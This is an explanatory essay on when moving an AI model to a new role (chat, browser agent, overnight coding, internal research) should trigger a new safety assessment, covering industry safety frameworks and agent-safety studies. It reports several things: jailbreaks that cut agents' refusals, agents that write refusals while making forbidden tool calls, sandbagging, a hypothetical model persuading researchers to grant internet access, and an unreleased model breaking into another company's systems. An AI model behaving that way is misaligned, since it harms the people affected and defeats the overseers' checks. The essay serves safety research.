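# When an AI model moves to a new role: what triggers a fresh safety assessment

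## What a new role changes and what a re-assessment trigger is

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release. Each test covers specific conditions, including which tools the model has, if any, how long it works and how closely people supervise it. Later, the developer or a customer may give the same model a different job. A model assessed as a chat assistant can end up booking travel, writing software overnight or running experiments inside the company that built it. A model's *role* consists of its tasks, tools, permissions, length of work and human oversight. A *re-assessment trigger* is a rule that names a change after which people must review an earlier safety assessment before relying on it. Developers wrote the first such rules around the training of new models, but a role can change without a new model.

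### One model in four roles

A hypothetical model, Heron, could fill four roles. As a chat assistant, it returns text and a person decides what to do with it. In a consumer product, it acts as an agent, taking many actions in a row towards a goal, such as comparing flights and then buying one. As an unattended coding agent, it edits and runs software while its user is elsewhere. As an internal research agent, it works for its own developer, with access to the company's code, computing clusters and staff messages. The research role is an example of *internal deployment*, which is practical use of a model by its developer, whether or not the model is ever sold. *External deployment* means making a model available to people outside the company. The table shows typical arrangements, but real products vary a good deal.

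| | Chat assistant | Agent in a consumer product | Unattended coding agent | Internal research agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions available | Write text, perhaps search the web | Browse, fill in forms, send messages, buy things | Edit files, run commands, install packages, submit code | Change research code, start training runs, read and post company messages |
| Permissions | Little beyond the conversation | The user's logged-in accounts | A code repository and the passwords stored with it | Access close to that of a staff researcher |
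| Length of a run | Seconds | Minutes | Minutes to hours | Hours to days |
| Who approves actions | The user, who acts on the text or ignores it | The user, often only at payment | Often nobody until the finished code comes up for review | Colleagues after the event, and automated monitors |
| Volume of use | Very large, open to the public | Large | Large among programmers | Few people, possibly many copies at once |
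| Worst plausible outcome | A user gets working help towards a weapon | Lost money, leaked private data | Harmful code reaches everyone who installs the software | Sabotaged research, or theft of the model itself |

From left to right, the columns differ most in how much can happen before a person looks. Risk doesn't simply rise in the same order. A chat assistant that helps someone build a weapon could do far more harm than a coding agent that wrecks a repository, and chat has the most users.

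The coding role has the best public figures, most of them from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, about its own product Claude Code. An Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026 found average use of 20 hours a week. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, from June 2026, puts Claude Code's output at 2.6 million public commits (saved sets of code changes) a week on the code-hosting site GitHub. The article also reports that human review of code had become the bottleneck inside Anthropic.

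Most runs are short, with a median of around 45 seconds in Anthropic's usage data, as quoted by the newsletter Latent Space. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that, among the longest-running sessions, the time Claude Code works before stopping nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that better models can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic also saw a slight decline after mid-January 2026 and suspects that a change in the mix of users contributed, since the user base doubled between January and mid-February. So the length of work, which helps define a role, rose and fell for reasons partly unconnected with the model. A rule that requires re-assessment only when a new model is released would have missed that part of the change.

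### Weights, systems and affordances

The *weights* are the numbers that a model acquires in training. Two products with the same weights can behave quite differently because each adds its own components: a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's words), databases the model can consult, and a *scaffold* (software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated turns). Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues therefore treat the whole system as the thing to audit in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, published by the testing organisation Apollo Research in November 2023. They give the example of a model with no skill at cyberattacks whose system prompt contains the manual for an attack tool. The model can learn from the manual as it reads, which gives the system a skill that the model alone lacked.

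Their central term is *affordances*: the actions that a model's surroundings allow it, such as running code, sending messages or reading files. With it they split the everyday notion of capability into three sets:

- *Absolute capabilities* are everything a system could do given any affordances whatever.
- *Contextual capabilities* are what it can do right now, with the affordances it has.
- *Reachable capabilities* are the contextual ones plus whatever it could do after obtaining further affordances from where it stands.

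Every contextual capability is also reachable, and every reachable capability is also absolute. Suppose Heron knows how to write a command that erases a customer database. In chat, the skill is only absolute, because Heron has no terminal. If Heron is given a terminal connected to that database, the skill becomes contextual. If the terminal has no such connection but Heron can open a file containing the database password, the skill is reachable but not contextual. A reviewer who reads only the list of granted permissions would miss the password. Sharkey and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a very capable system uses its one channel to its researchers to persuade them to give it internet access.

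On this account, new tools leave absolute capabilities unchanged but enlarge the other two sets. Prompts and databases can enlarge the absolute set as well. Keeping the same weights is less reassuring than it sounds, because a move from chat to coding usually gives the model both a terminal and pages of instructions on how to use it.

The framework also gives less weight to the line between training and deployment, which many earlier proposals had treated as the main checkpoint. Sharkey and colleagues think the line matters only because it roughly coincides with a jump in affordances. One of their examples of an excessive affordance is root access (full administrator control) to a supercomputing cluster, which a developer could give to a model it never releases. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models handle long tasks, argued in January 2025 that testing before public release is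 an inadequate way to manage risk, because models can be dangerous before they are released.

A safety assessment has to establish both what a model can do (its capabilities) and what it tends to do in a given setting (its *propensities*). GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, usually refused to write harmful content, but users who got round its refusals showed that it could. Sharkey and colleagues point out that capabilities and propensities call for different evidence. One success in any setting proves that a model has a dangerous capability, but testers need a representative sample from an enormous range of settings to learn its propensities. A new role adds settings that the old sample may have left out.

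I think a new role doesn't require a new *capability evaluation* if the earlier one was done well. Such an evaluation tests what a model can do at its best, and *elicitation* is the effort, through prompts, tools or extra training, to bring out that performance. If testers gave Heron the best available scaffold before its release as a chat assistant, they have already measured what it could do as a coding agent, and a second round would find nothing new. This argument applies only to capability, and it is weaker if the elicitation was poor.

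OpenAI's current framework, excerpted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), treats the result of any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may later do. The argument also doesn't cover *safeguards*, the measures that lower risk, such as refusal training, monitoring or restricted permissions. A filter that checks conversations for dangerous questions may not do much to stop a dangerous sequence of terminal commands.

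### Safety frameworks and their first triggers

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on how it assesses severe risks and what it does about them. Most set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer must have stronger security or safeguards in place. Anthropic described its own as having an "if-then" structure. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and in its December 2025 count twelve companies had published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. By then, twenty companies had promised to publish one, sixteen of them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed Mistral AI and Zhipu AI among the signatories still without one. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the frameworks and found that a company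 adopting every leading practice of its peers would score 51%, almost triple the median.

The early triggers were based on training compute. In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", roughly the computing power needed to train a model of the same quality without any improvement in training methods. The company aimed to set its warning level a factor of six below the level it considered dangerous. A model just below the warning level at one test could therefore increase fourfold in effective compute before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) committed the company to evaluations as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic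 breakthrough.

Moving Heron from chat to coding doesn't change its effective compute, so the move wouldn't set off a trigger based on compute growth. Anthropic's policy did have a second trigger, a test every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools, and Heron would have been tested eventually. But Claude Code's longest runs nearly doubled in length within three months.

Both companies had considered agents and internal use. Anthropic's 2023 text lists a model escaping during internal use among its risks. OpenAI's beta grades autonomy from single actions on instruction, through chains of actions, to open-ended machine-learning work on a production codebase. These grades look much like the table of roles above, but they measure what a model can do, so a model's grade doesn't change when its role does. Both companies have since rewritten these documents, and some newer frameworks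 mention changed conditions of use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July.

### The five parts of a trigger

A re-assessment trigger must specify the event that fires it, the earlier assessment that serves as the baseline, the test for whether a change is material, who decides, and what happens next. Suppose a developer assessed its model Heron in March as a chat assistant with web search. In September, a product team wants Heron to work overnight in customers' code repositories, with a terminal and permission to submit code.

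The event has to be something that people in the company can notice and date. For Heron, it could be the team's request for terminal access, a higher limit on running time, or the removal of human approval for each command. Some role changes happen without such an event. Latent Space reports that new Claude Code users let the agent act without approval about 20% of the time and that the share rises with experience, so oversight shifts even though the developer has changed nothing. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so they may be supervising differently rather than less. To catch this kind of drift, Heron's developer would need to define an event based on usage data, such as the longest runs reaching twice the length assumed in the March assessment.

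A careless choice of baseline can keep a re-assessment rule from ever triggering. Suppose the developer must re-assess when running time grows fivefold, and Heron's limit goes from 10 minutes to 30, then to 90, then to 270. If each approval becomes the next baseline, each step only triples the limit and the rule never triggers, although the total growth is 27-fold. If the baseline stays at the last full evaluation, the rule triggers at 90 minutes. The baseline also has to record the assumptions behind it. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It records those assumptions better than a table of scores does, because it specifies the use.

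A *material change* is one large enough to require re-assessment under the rule's criterion, and how strict a trigger is depends mostly on that criterion. If the criterion is whether the model's scores have risen, the developer may rerun the March tests, get the same results and stop there. A different criterion is whether any statement that the March assessment relied on has become false or unsupported. Suppose the assessment relied on three statements: a person reads every output before anything happens, Heron fails at network intrusion when given tools for half an hour, and Heron refuses harmful requests in conversation. Overnight work makes the first statement false. Eight-hour runs leave the second unsupported, and instructions hidden in a customer's files leave the third unsupported.

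A re-assessment trigger can also be too sensitive. Sharkey and colleagues want audits of proposed changes to distribution, plugins, scaffolding and guardrails, and renewed audits when a retrieval database changes. Product teams may make such changes every week, and if each one led to a full evaluation, staff would soon learn to describe their changes in ways that avoided it. The proposal is easier to defend if "audit" is read in the paper's broad sense, which includes risk assessment and scenario planning as well as testing.

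Someone then has to decide whether the change calls for a fresh assessment, and the product team is a poor choice because it wants to launch. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Heron's developer might have the product team describe the change and a safety officer from outside the team rule on it in writing. This still depends on the product team to report the change.

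The response to a trigger can range from a light check, through a full evaluation and new safeguards, to a halt. Sharkey and colleagues see little purpose in evaluations without an enforceable plan for acting on the results. Anthropic's 2023 policy included a graded plan. If a model reached a warning level, training would continue under the next tier of protections if they were ready, and otherwise pause. If a model already on sale turned out to be more capable than its tests had shown, the company would stop supplying new customers and examine existing uses for serious risks.

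For Heron, the safety officer might start with a two-day check that repeats the intrusion tests with a terminal and an eight-hour limit. In March Heron solved 4 of 20 tasks, and now it solves 9. That result triggers a full evaluation. Until the evaluation ends, the officer caps runs at 30 minutes and requires a person to approve every code submission. If the team can't enforce those limits, the overnight product doesn't launch.

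## Why test results from one role may not hold in another

Heron's developer could have run the eight-hour intrusion test in March, before anyone proposed overnight work. More generally, the best argument against re-assessing a model whenever its role changes is that the result of testing it once at full strength covers every weaker use.

### The case for testing once

In the full version of the argument, testers use the best scaffold, give the model plenty of computing time and every tool that a later role might include, and test a version that doesn't refuse. This setup lets the model do anything it could do in a weaker one. If it still fails to break into a test network, a chat assistant or a booking agent with the same weights will fail too.

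Section 3.1 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) calls for tests that approximate everything an adversary could get out of the model. Testers use the highest-capability settings, the best scaffolds they can find and a version that almost never refuses requests for safety reasons, which may have to be a separate variant. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, the tests should include fine-tuning, because outsiders could fine-tune the model too. The biological weapons tests cover both the information a model provides and its ability to use tools, for example to order materials online, which a developer would miss by testing only chat answers.

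A test result that doesn't depend on the model's role has advantages beyond saving the cost of repeat tests. An attacker who gets access to a model often chooses the scaffold too, so the developer's intended product is a poor guide to what the attacker can achieve. A product team also gains nothing by describing an agent as a chat feature if the result is the same for both.

The argument has two premises, and either can fail. The first is that the testers reached the model's best performance. In the same section, OpenAI cautions that a single elicitation gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because scaffolds and elicitation methods keep improving. The company says it watches for better methods and reassesses its evaluations as needed. A model may also perform worse in a test than in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's response is to find an elicitation method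 that overcomes sandbagging, or else to assume a cautiously high estimate of the model's capability.

The other premise is that every later role lets the model do less than the test did. This is plausible for a booking agent but much less so for an internal research agent, because few test environments reproduce everything such an agent can do.

Much of the argument still holds. If Heron failed the March test by a wide margin, even with generous tools and no refusals, moving it to a narrower role gives little reason to repeat the test.

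### What a full-strength test leaves out

Testing once works best for a weak model. If Heron can't do a dangerous task at all, it hardly matters how it behaves or who watches it. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracks, but that it was close to the point where those limitations would no longer be enough. Past that point, safety depends on whether the model does the dangerous things it can do, whether safeguards stop it, and how many chances it gets, none of which a full-strength capability test measures.

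A test with refusals removed can't measure propensity, because refusing is part of how the model would behave in use. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 malicious tasks for agents, such as finding a passport forger and emailing an order, and a harmless counterpart for each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 82% on the harmless tasks, which is a fair measure of its skill. It scored 13.5% on the malicious tasks because it refused most of them. After the testers added a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get a model past its refusals, the score rose to 68.7%, and on the tasks that the model no longer refused it was 81.9%. Its skill therefore stayed at about 82%. A test with refusals removed would have found that figure, which is a correct upper bound, but it wouldn't have shown whether to expect 13.5% or 68.7% in use.

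Safeguards depend on the role even more directly. OpenAI's framework has staff list how severe harm could arise in the proposed deployment, choose safeguards for each route to harm, and set a measure and a pass mark for how well each safeguard works. Some of the claims staff may rely on are about the model, for example that it applies human values consistently in new settings. If such a claim is true, it should still hold in a new role. Others are about the model's surroundings, for example that it lacks the permissions or output channels to cause the harm, and a new role can suddenly make these false. OpenAI expects that most deployments can reuse existing safeguards with few additions. That may well be right for a series of similar chat products, and a separate scope rule in the framework covers significant changes in deployment conditions.

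*Exposure* is how many chances a role gives a model to do harm and how much damage each chance could lead to. It depends on how many people use the model, how long it runs and what its permissions allow. A capability test could give the same result whether the model runs once a day or a million times a day.

### Chat refusals and browser agents

The simplest test of whether good behaviour carries over is to give the same model the same harmful request in two settings. Kumar, Lau and colleagues did this with models from 2024 in *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (2025). They collected 100 harmful requests in chat form and rewrote each as a task for an agent with a web browser, changing as little as they could. For instance, a request to write a blackmail message became a request to write one and send it to a given address. They built 40 imitation websites so that the agents wouldn't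 post on real ones, and watched the agents in the 23 tasks that needed the real internet or a borrowed test site.

OpenAI's GPT-4o went along with 12 of the 100 requests as a chatbot and attempted 74 as a browser agent. As agents, the other seven models attempted between 10 (Meta's Llama 3.1) and 67 (GPT-4 Turbo). The increase from chatbot to agent was large in some models and small in others, and it was smallest in Llama 3.1 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

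Kumar and colleagues also tried to find out what caused the drop in refusals. Because agents read long web pages, the researchers put a page of about 25,000 tokens (word fragments) in front of the chat requests. Only Google's Gemini 1.5 became noticeably more compliant. They then gave the chat models dummy tools for actions such as sending email, and the models refused about as reliably as before. The drop appeared only in the complete agent, which sees the state of the browser, keeps a history of its own actions and acts repeatedly. The researchers guess that developers had trained refusals for chat and for single tool calls, but not for this combination.

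A sample of 100 is small, but sampling error alone could hardly explain the difference between 12 and 74. The rewriting is a bigger concern, because the browser versions contain extra details and a specific target. Kumar and colleagues used only one agent scaffold, after dropping another that couldn't complete harmless tasks, and allowed at most ten steps. GPT-4o did most of the judging and made errors in both directions. The figures also count attempts, whether or not the agent would have succeeded.

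*AgentHarm* covers more tools and longer sequences, but its main results come from agents alone, so they can't show how behaviour changes from chat. Mistral AI's Mistral Large 2 refused only 1.1% of the malicious tasks, but it might have refused few in chat as well. The jailbreak results are more useful for assessing a change of role. Andriushchenko and colleagues took a jailbreak written for chatbots, adapted it slightly to mention tool calls, and cut GPT-4o's refusals from 48.9% to 13.6%. An attacker could therefore reuse a jailbreak developed for the chat product, so the developer couldn't count on that product's defences to protect the agent.

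*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) summarises two further comparisons. Chiang and colleagues found that a web agent failed to refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, although the underlying model refused all of them when used on its own. Saha and colleagues found that placing a model inside a coding agent multiplied the success rate of attacks by 1.6 on average, and that up to a third of the outputs were harmful code that would run as written.

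### Written refusals and tool calls

Kumar and colleagues noticed that some agents apologised, declined a task and then carried on with it. In one log, an agent built on OpenAI's o1-mini wrote that it couldn't help, then filled in a false name on a registration form. Two groups have since measured how common this is.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six leading models as of February 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Each model worked in a simulated office, such as a drug company or a law firm, with four or five tools and some records it was not supposed to open. Most of the requests used jailbreak techniques. The researchers checked every tool call using fixed rules rather than an AI judge, and separately checked whether the model's final message contained a refusal.

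GPT-5.2 did worst when its system prompt encouraged it to use tools. It gave a clean written refusal in 266 runs, but in 211 of those (79%) it had attempted a forbidden call. Claude Sonnet 4.5's figure under the same prompt was 7%. In some of these runs, the model may have opened the records, realised what they were and then declined to pass them on. Cartagena and Teixeira accept that they can't always tell, but they count the lookup itself as the violation. That seems right when a patient's file has been opened.

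*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports a similar pattern in seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The requests were plainly harmful and used no jailbreak. Of the models' harmful tool calls, 33.6% came with a genuine written refusal in the same turn. A monitor that takes a refusal to mean nothing happened would therefore miss about a third of the harmful calls.

The two experiments show that a safeguard built to read text can fail in a role where the harm is in the actions. Neither shows that models become less cautious when they move from chat, because *Mind the GAP* has no chat-only arm and the 33.6% figure is for words and actions in a single turn. Cartagena and Teixeira also tested a safeguard that checks actions, using rules to block forbidden calls and hide personal data. It cut leaks of personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The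 models kept attempting forbidden calls at about the same rate, although the experiment could have missed a change smaller than 10 to 13 points.

The results varied with the system prompt, even though the weights and tools stayed the same. With a neutral prompt, GPT-5.2 avoided all forbidden calls in 31% of runs. Adding a paragraph that told it to check authorisation first raised this to 73%, while adding one that encouraged tool use lowered it to 16%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 varied less, from 74% to 95%. A new role nearly always brings a new system prompt, and one written for an unattended coding agent is likely to encourage tool use. So even results from a test with tools may not hold in another role with the same tools.

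Claude scored well partly because it often did nothing. Under the neutral prompt it made no tool calls in 74% of runs, so it couldn't make a forbidden one in those runs. When Cartagena and Teixeira counted only runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls just 11% to 24% of the time. This comparison is a little unfair to Claude, since the runs in which a cautious model decides to act aren't a random sample. Still, an overnight coding agent that avoids its tools is useless, so its developer will push it to use them. If a model's good record in an earlier role came mostly from inaction, it will then lose what kept it safe.

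### The same request with and without tools

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent comparison. It presents each harmful request in three matched versions: plain chat, chat with tools, and chat with tools plus jailbreak-style pressure. The requests came from finance, healthcare, education and law, and the tools included functions to wire money, retrieve a patient's record or change a grade. Five open-weight models each received 384 of these triples. The study used an AI judge to identify refusals in the chat replies and fixed rules to identify unsafe tool calls, such as those that asked for protected data or left out a required approval.

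Their main measure is the share of requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call in the version with tools. This share ranged from 10% to 52%. The last column of the table gives the same share for requests that the model did not refuse in chat, calculated from their published rates.

| Model | Requests refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools, if refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools, if not refused in chat |
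|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Every model is less likely to make an unsafe call on a request it refuses in chat, as the last two columns show. For Llama and Gemma, the chance is roughly half what it is for other requests. For Qwen, which refuses three-quarters of harmful requests in chat, it is barely lower. A developer who looked only at chat refusals would rank Qwen and Llama as equals, although Qwen makes unsafe calls on refused requests more than twice as often as Llama. Command R's figures are low partly because it rarely used tools. It called one on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

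Jailbreak-style pressure increased unsafe calls by less than access to tools alone had. It raised Qwen's rate from 52% to 66% and Mistral's from 29% to 35%, and made little difference to the other three models. A system prompt with explicit safety reminders lowered the rate for every model. Gemma's fell from 25% under a neutral prompt to 3%, but Qwen still made unsafe calls on 39% of the requests it had refused in chat.

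Gupta and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in their design. The versions with tools are also worded differently because they name the tools to be used, so some of the difference in results may come from the wording. A fourth version, with the tool-oriented wording but no tools, would have separated the two effects. The models wrote tool calls but no software carried them out, so the experiment covers one step and none of the consequences. Between 1.4% and 3.4% of harmless runs also broke the rules, which gives an idea of the background error. The models are also fairly small and run without a developer's product safeguards.

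Gupta and colleagues found large gaps using little more than a list of tools, with no memory and no repeated turns. This is hard to reconcile with the browser study, where dummy tools left refusals almost intact. The two studies used different models and different wording, and either could explain the disagreement. Nobody can yet say with confidence whether the tools, the instructions or the repeated turns reduce safety the most. A re-assessment trigger based on one particular feature, such as terminal access, therefore depends on a guess about which feature matters.

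### Why refusals carry over only in part

Kumar and colleagues suspect that refusal training covered too few agent tasks. If so, developers can add more, and the gap should shrink in later models. Cartagena and Teixeira hypothesize a more fundamental cause. A model may choose its words and its tool calls through partly separate processes, so training on words may affect only the words. This remains a hypothesis because they observed the models' behaviour but not their internals.

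For each of five models, Gupta and colleagues computed a "refusal direction", the average difference between the model's internal activity on harmful chat requests and on harmless ones. When tools were present, activity along this direction fell in four of the models. In all five, lower activity was associated with unsafe calls, and it predicted them with a score between 0.76 and 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These results look more like one signal that weakens when tools are present than two separate processes, at least in Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. In Llama and Command R, the direction computed with tools was rather different from the one computed in chat.

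They then restored the signal to its chat level and checked which unsafe calls disappeared. In Gemma, 90% disappeared, but in the other four models only 13% to 34% did. In most of those cases, the model stopped calling tools. At least 80% of the calls that the models still made were unsafe. The weakened signal is therefore part of the explanation, and it seems to affect whether a model acts more than how safely it acts.

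Some evidence suggests that training can close the gap. *Before Retrieval Begins* reports a small pilot in which fine-tuning on plain written refusals also reduced harmful tool calls in three combinations of model and training recipe, without harming the harmless behaviour tested. The same recipe didn't transfer cleanly to every model, and each combination had only one training run. Together with the small drops for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 as browser agents, this suggests that good chat behaviour can carry over, but the developer has to measure whether it has in a given model.

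In all these experiments, a person asks the model to do something harmful, so they measure whether it refuses. They don't test whether a model given a harmless task would cause harm unasked, for example by deleting a test it can't pass or using a password it happened to find. This may be the greater worry for an unattended coding agent, and chat offers few chances to observe it.

### From clean tests to long runs

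Suppose the March assessment included 3,000 trials in which Heron could have done something seriously wrong, and it never did. This sounds reassuring, and for a chat assistant it may be. If *p* is the chance of a failure in one trial, the chance of 3,000 clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*) to the power 3,000. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%$$

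Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Now suppose that an overnight run contains 500 consequential decisions, such as deleting a file, installing a package or submitting code. If each has a 0.1% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one failure in the run is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{500} \approx 39\%$$

The 39% is close to the highest chance of failure that is plausible after the clean test, and Heron's true failure rate could be far lower, or zero. If we treat every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the test, the chance of a failure in the next 500 decisions is 500 in 3,501, or about 14%, which is still high for a product that works while its user is asleep.

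Much lower rates still produce failures if the volume is high. The table assumes runs of 500 decisions and 1,000 runs a day.

| Failure rate per decision | Clean trials needed to support it as a 95% bound | Chance of at least one failure in a run | Average failures per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 39% | 500 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 4.9% | 50 |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 0.5% | 5 |

Longer runs also raise the chance of at least one failure. If runs grow from 500 decisions to 1,000, the 39% becomes 63%, even with the same weights and the same failure rate per decision. Such an increase is realistic, given the growth in Claude Code's longest runs. A monitor that checks each action and blocks nine failures out of ten would cut the 39% to about 5%, provided that it catches as large a share of failures in the new role as it did in its own tests.

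The calculation assumes independence in two places. First, the 0.1% bound is valid only if the 3,000 trials are separate pieces of evidence, but testers often run the same prompt many times. If they ran 100 prompts 30 times each, and Heron always behaved the same way on a given prompt, they have only 100 pieces of evidence, and the bound rises to about 3%. Cartagena and Teixeira ran each configuration three times and acknowledge that the repeats are correlated, which makes their standard errors too small. To check their results, they kept one randomly chosen run per configuration, and 13 of their 16 significant differences between system prompts remained significant.

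Second, the 39% figure is correct only if the decisions within a run are independent. Failures may instead cluster, because a model that misunderstands its task at the start can get many later decisions wrong. At the same average failure rate, fewer runs would then contain a failure, but those runs would contain many. Clustering doesn't change the average of five failures a day, but that average could come from 500 failures on one day in every hundred and none on the others. All 1,000 runs use the same weights, so a hidden instruction in a popular software package could mislead hundreds of them at once.

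Heron's developer can treat each whole run as one trial, which avoids assuming anything about the decisions within it. Three hundred clean, full-length runs would put the bound at about 1% per run. Those runs would contain 150,000 decisions, and they would still have to be independent, with varied tasks and repositories.

Applying the chat result to overnight coding assumes that the failure rate is the same in both roles, which more chat trials can't establish. If the true rate in the new role were 1%, ten times the bound from chat, a run of 500 decisions would almost certainly contain a failure. The rate could also be lower than in chat, because safety tests are full of hostile requests and most decisions in a code repository are routine. There is no factor for converting one rate into the other. In the five models that Gupta and colleagues tested, the share of chat refusals that turned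 into unsafe calls varied fivefold, and neither model size nor chat refusal rate predicted it. To get a usable number, Heron's developer would have to run the trials with the terminal, instructions and eight-hour limit that customers will have.

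## Which changes the company safety frameworks count as a new deployment

Heron's developer can't tell from a clean record in chat how the model will behave when it works overnight in a customer's repository. Apart from any legal requirements, a few sentences in the developer's own safety framework determine whether it must test Heron again. Most of these trigger clauses require a new assessment when a model is more capable, some after a set period, and a few when people use an existing model differently. Heron's weights stay the same when it moves from chat to coding, so a capability clause usually won't require a new assessment, and a time clause will require one only at the next scheduled date.

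OpenAI has the most explicit clause on changed use, but in August 2026 the company announced that the framework containing it would change.

### The state of OpenAI's rewrite

Two events led to the announcement. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI had also found early evidence that Astra, another unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level of cyberattack capability, the highest in its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework. In its own post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described a more modest change. It promised to "evolve" the framework to connect safeguards across training and deployment and better reflect the environments in which models operate.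 A framework that gave real weight to environments would probably cover roles in more detail.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, still appears to apply. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra as Critical under the existing framework and linked to the April 2025 version. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* mentioned work on a framework to codify safety documentation, but for large training runs. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists an updated Model Spec (the company's rules for how models should behave) and a tool for stopping AI workloads among the posts from 7 October to 9 November, but no new Preparedness Framework.

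OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, posted on 18 November, arranges safeguards by stage. Models stay in sandboxes during research, undergo alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and get protections against misuse and misalignment at scale during external deployment. Heron's move from chat to overnight coding is entirely within the external stage, so a rule that requires review only when the stage changes would not cover it.

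### OpenAI's clause on changed conditions

Version 2 relies on two documents. A Capabilities Report collects the results of dangerous-capability tests. A Safeguards Report sets out the safeguards for a particular deployment and the evidence that they work. OpenAI applies the framework to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, if no existing Safeguards Report addresses the corresponding risks. It gives four examples:

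- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally;
- any agentic system, including significant agents used only inside the company, that substantially advances the capability frontier;
- any significant change in an existing model's deployment conditions, such as enabling fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding significant new features, that makes an existing report "no longer reasonably applicable";
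- incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) with unexpectedly significant increases in capability.

The example about agents seems to fit Heron, but it depends on whether a product advances the capability frontier. A coding product built on six-month-old weights rarely will, however freely it acts.

The changed-conditions clause fits much better. Its test is whether a written report still applies, which is close to asking whether any statement behind the March assessment has become false or unsupported. A developer couldn't satisfy it just by showing that Heron's scores had stayed the same.

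The wording leaves some doubt about what counts as a condition. Fine-tuning and released weights let outsiders do more to a model. Terminal access would presumably be a "significant new feature". Longer runs, fewer human approvals and a larger user base are deployment conditions in the ordinary sense, but OpenAI doesn't name them. A team that raised Heron's limit from 30 minutes to eight hours might in good faith regard this as a new setting on an existing feature.

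The framework also doesn't make clear whether a changed deployment must meet the general rule. OpenAI introduces the list as examples of "such covered deployments", which suggests that it must. In that case, a change that makes a report obsolete could still fall outside the framework if the model has no plausible chance of reaching a threshold.

A footnote says that if a model didn't cross the High threshold (the level below Critical), versions that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantizes from it will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. (Quantizing stores the weights less precisely to save computing power.) Developers often fine-tune a model for a new job, so a "Heron Code" would start with this presumption in its favour. The presumption is reasonable for a cheaper copy doing the same work, but less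 so for a model fine-tuned to work alone, because the fine-tuning may change what the model tends to do without making it much more capable.

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework sets no fixed interval for retesting a model. It also drops the 2023 beta's trigger at a doubling of effective compute, without mentioning this in its list of key changes. OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year and to reassess its evaluations as elicitation methods improve, but a model could still go indefinitely without being retested if nobody regards its deployment as changed.

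When it is ambiguous whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision. Company leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and also appoints its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. This at least puts ambiguous cases before people outside the product team, but the scope section doesn't require a product team to refer a change it considers unambiguous.

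### Heron under version 2

Suppose that Heron's developer has adopted OpenAI's framework word for word. The result depends on how capable Heron is.

Suppose Heron is below the High threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores on automated tests that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. Suppose the indicative threshold here is 8 of 20 network-intrusion tasks. In March, with tools and a half-hour limit, Heron solved 4. In September, someone has to decide whether the overnight product has a plausible chance of reaching the High threshold, and the best evidence available is the March score. A product team could conclude from that score that no new assessment is due. In the earlier example, Heron solved 9 tasks in the eight-hour test, but the developer would learn this only by running the test it was unsure it needed.

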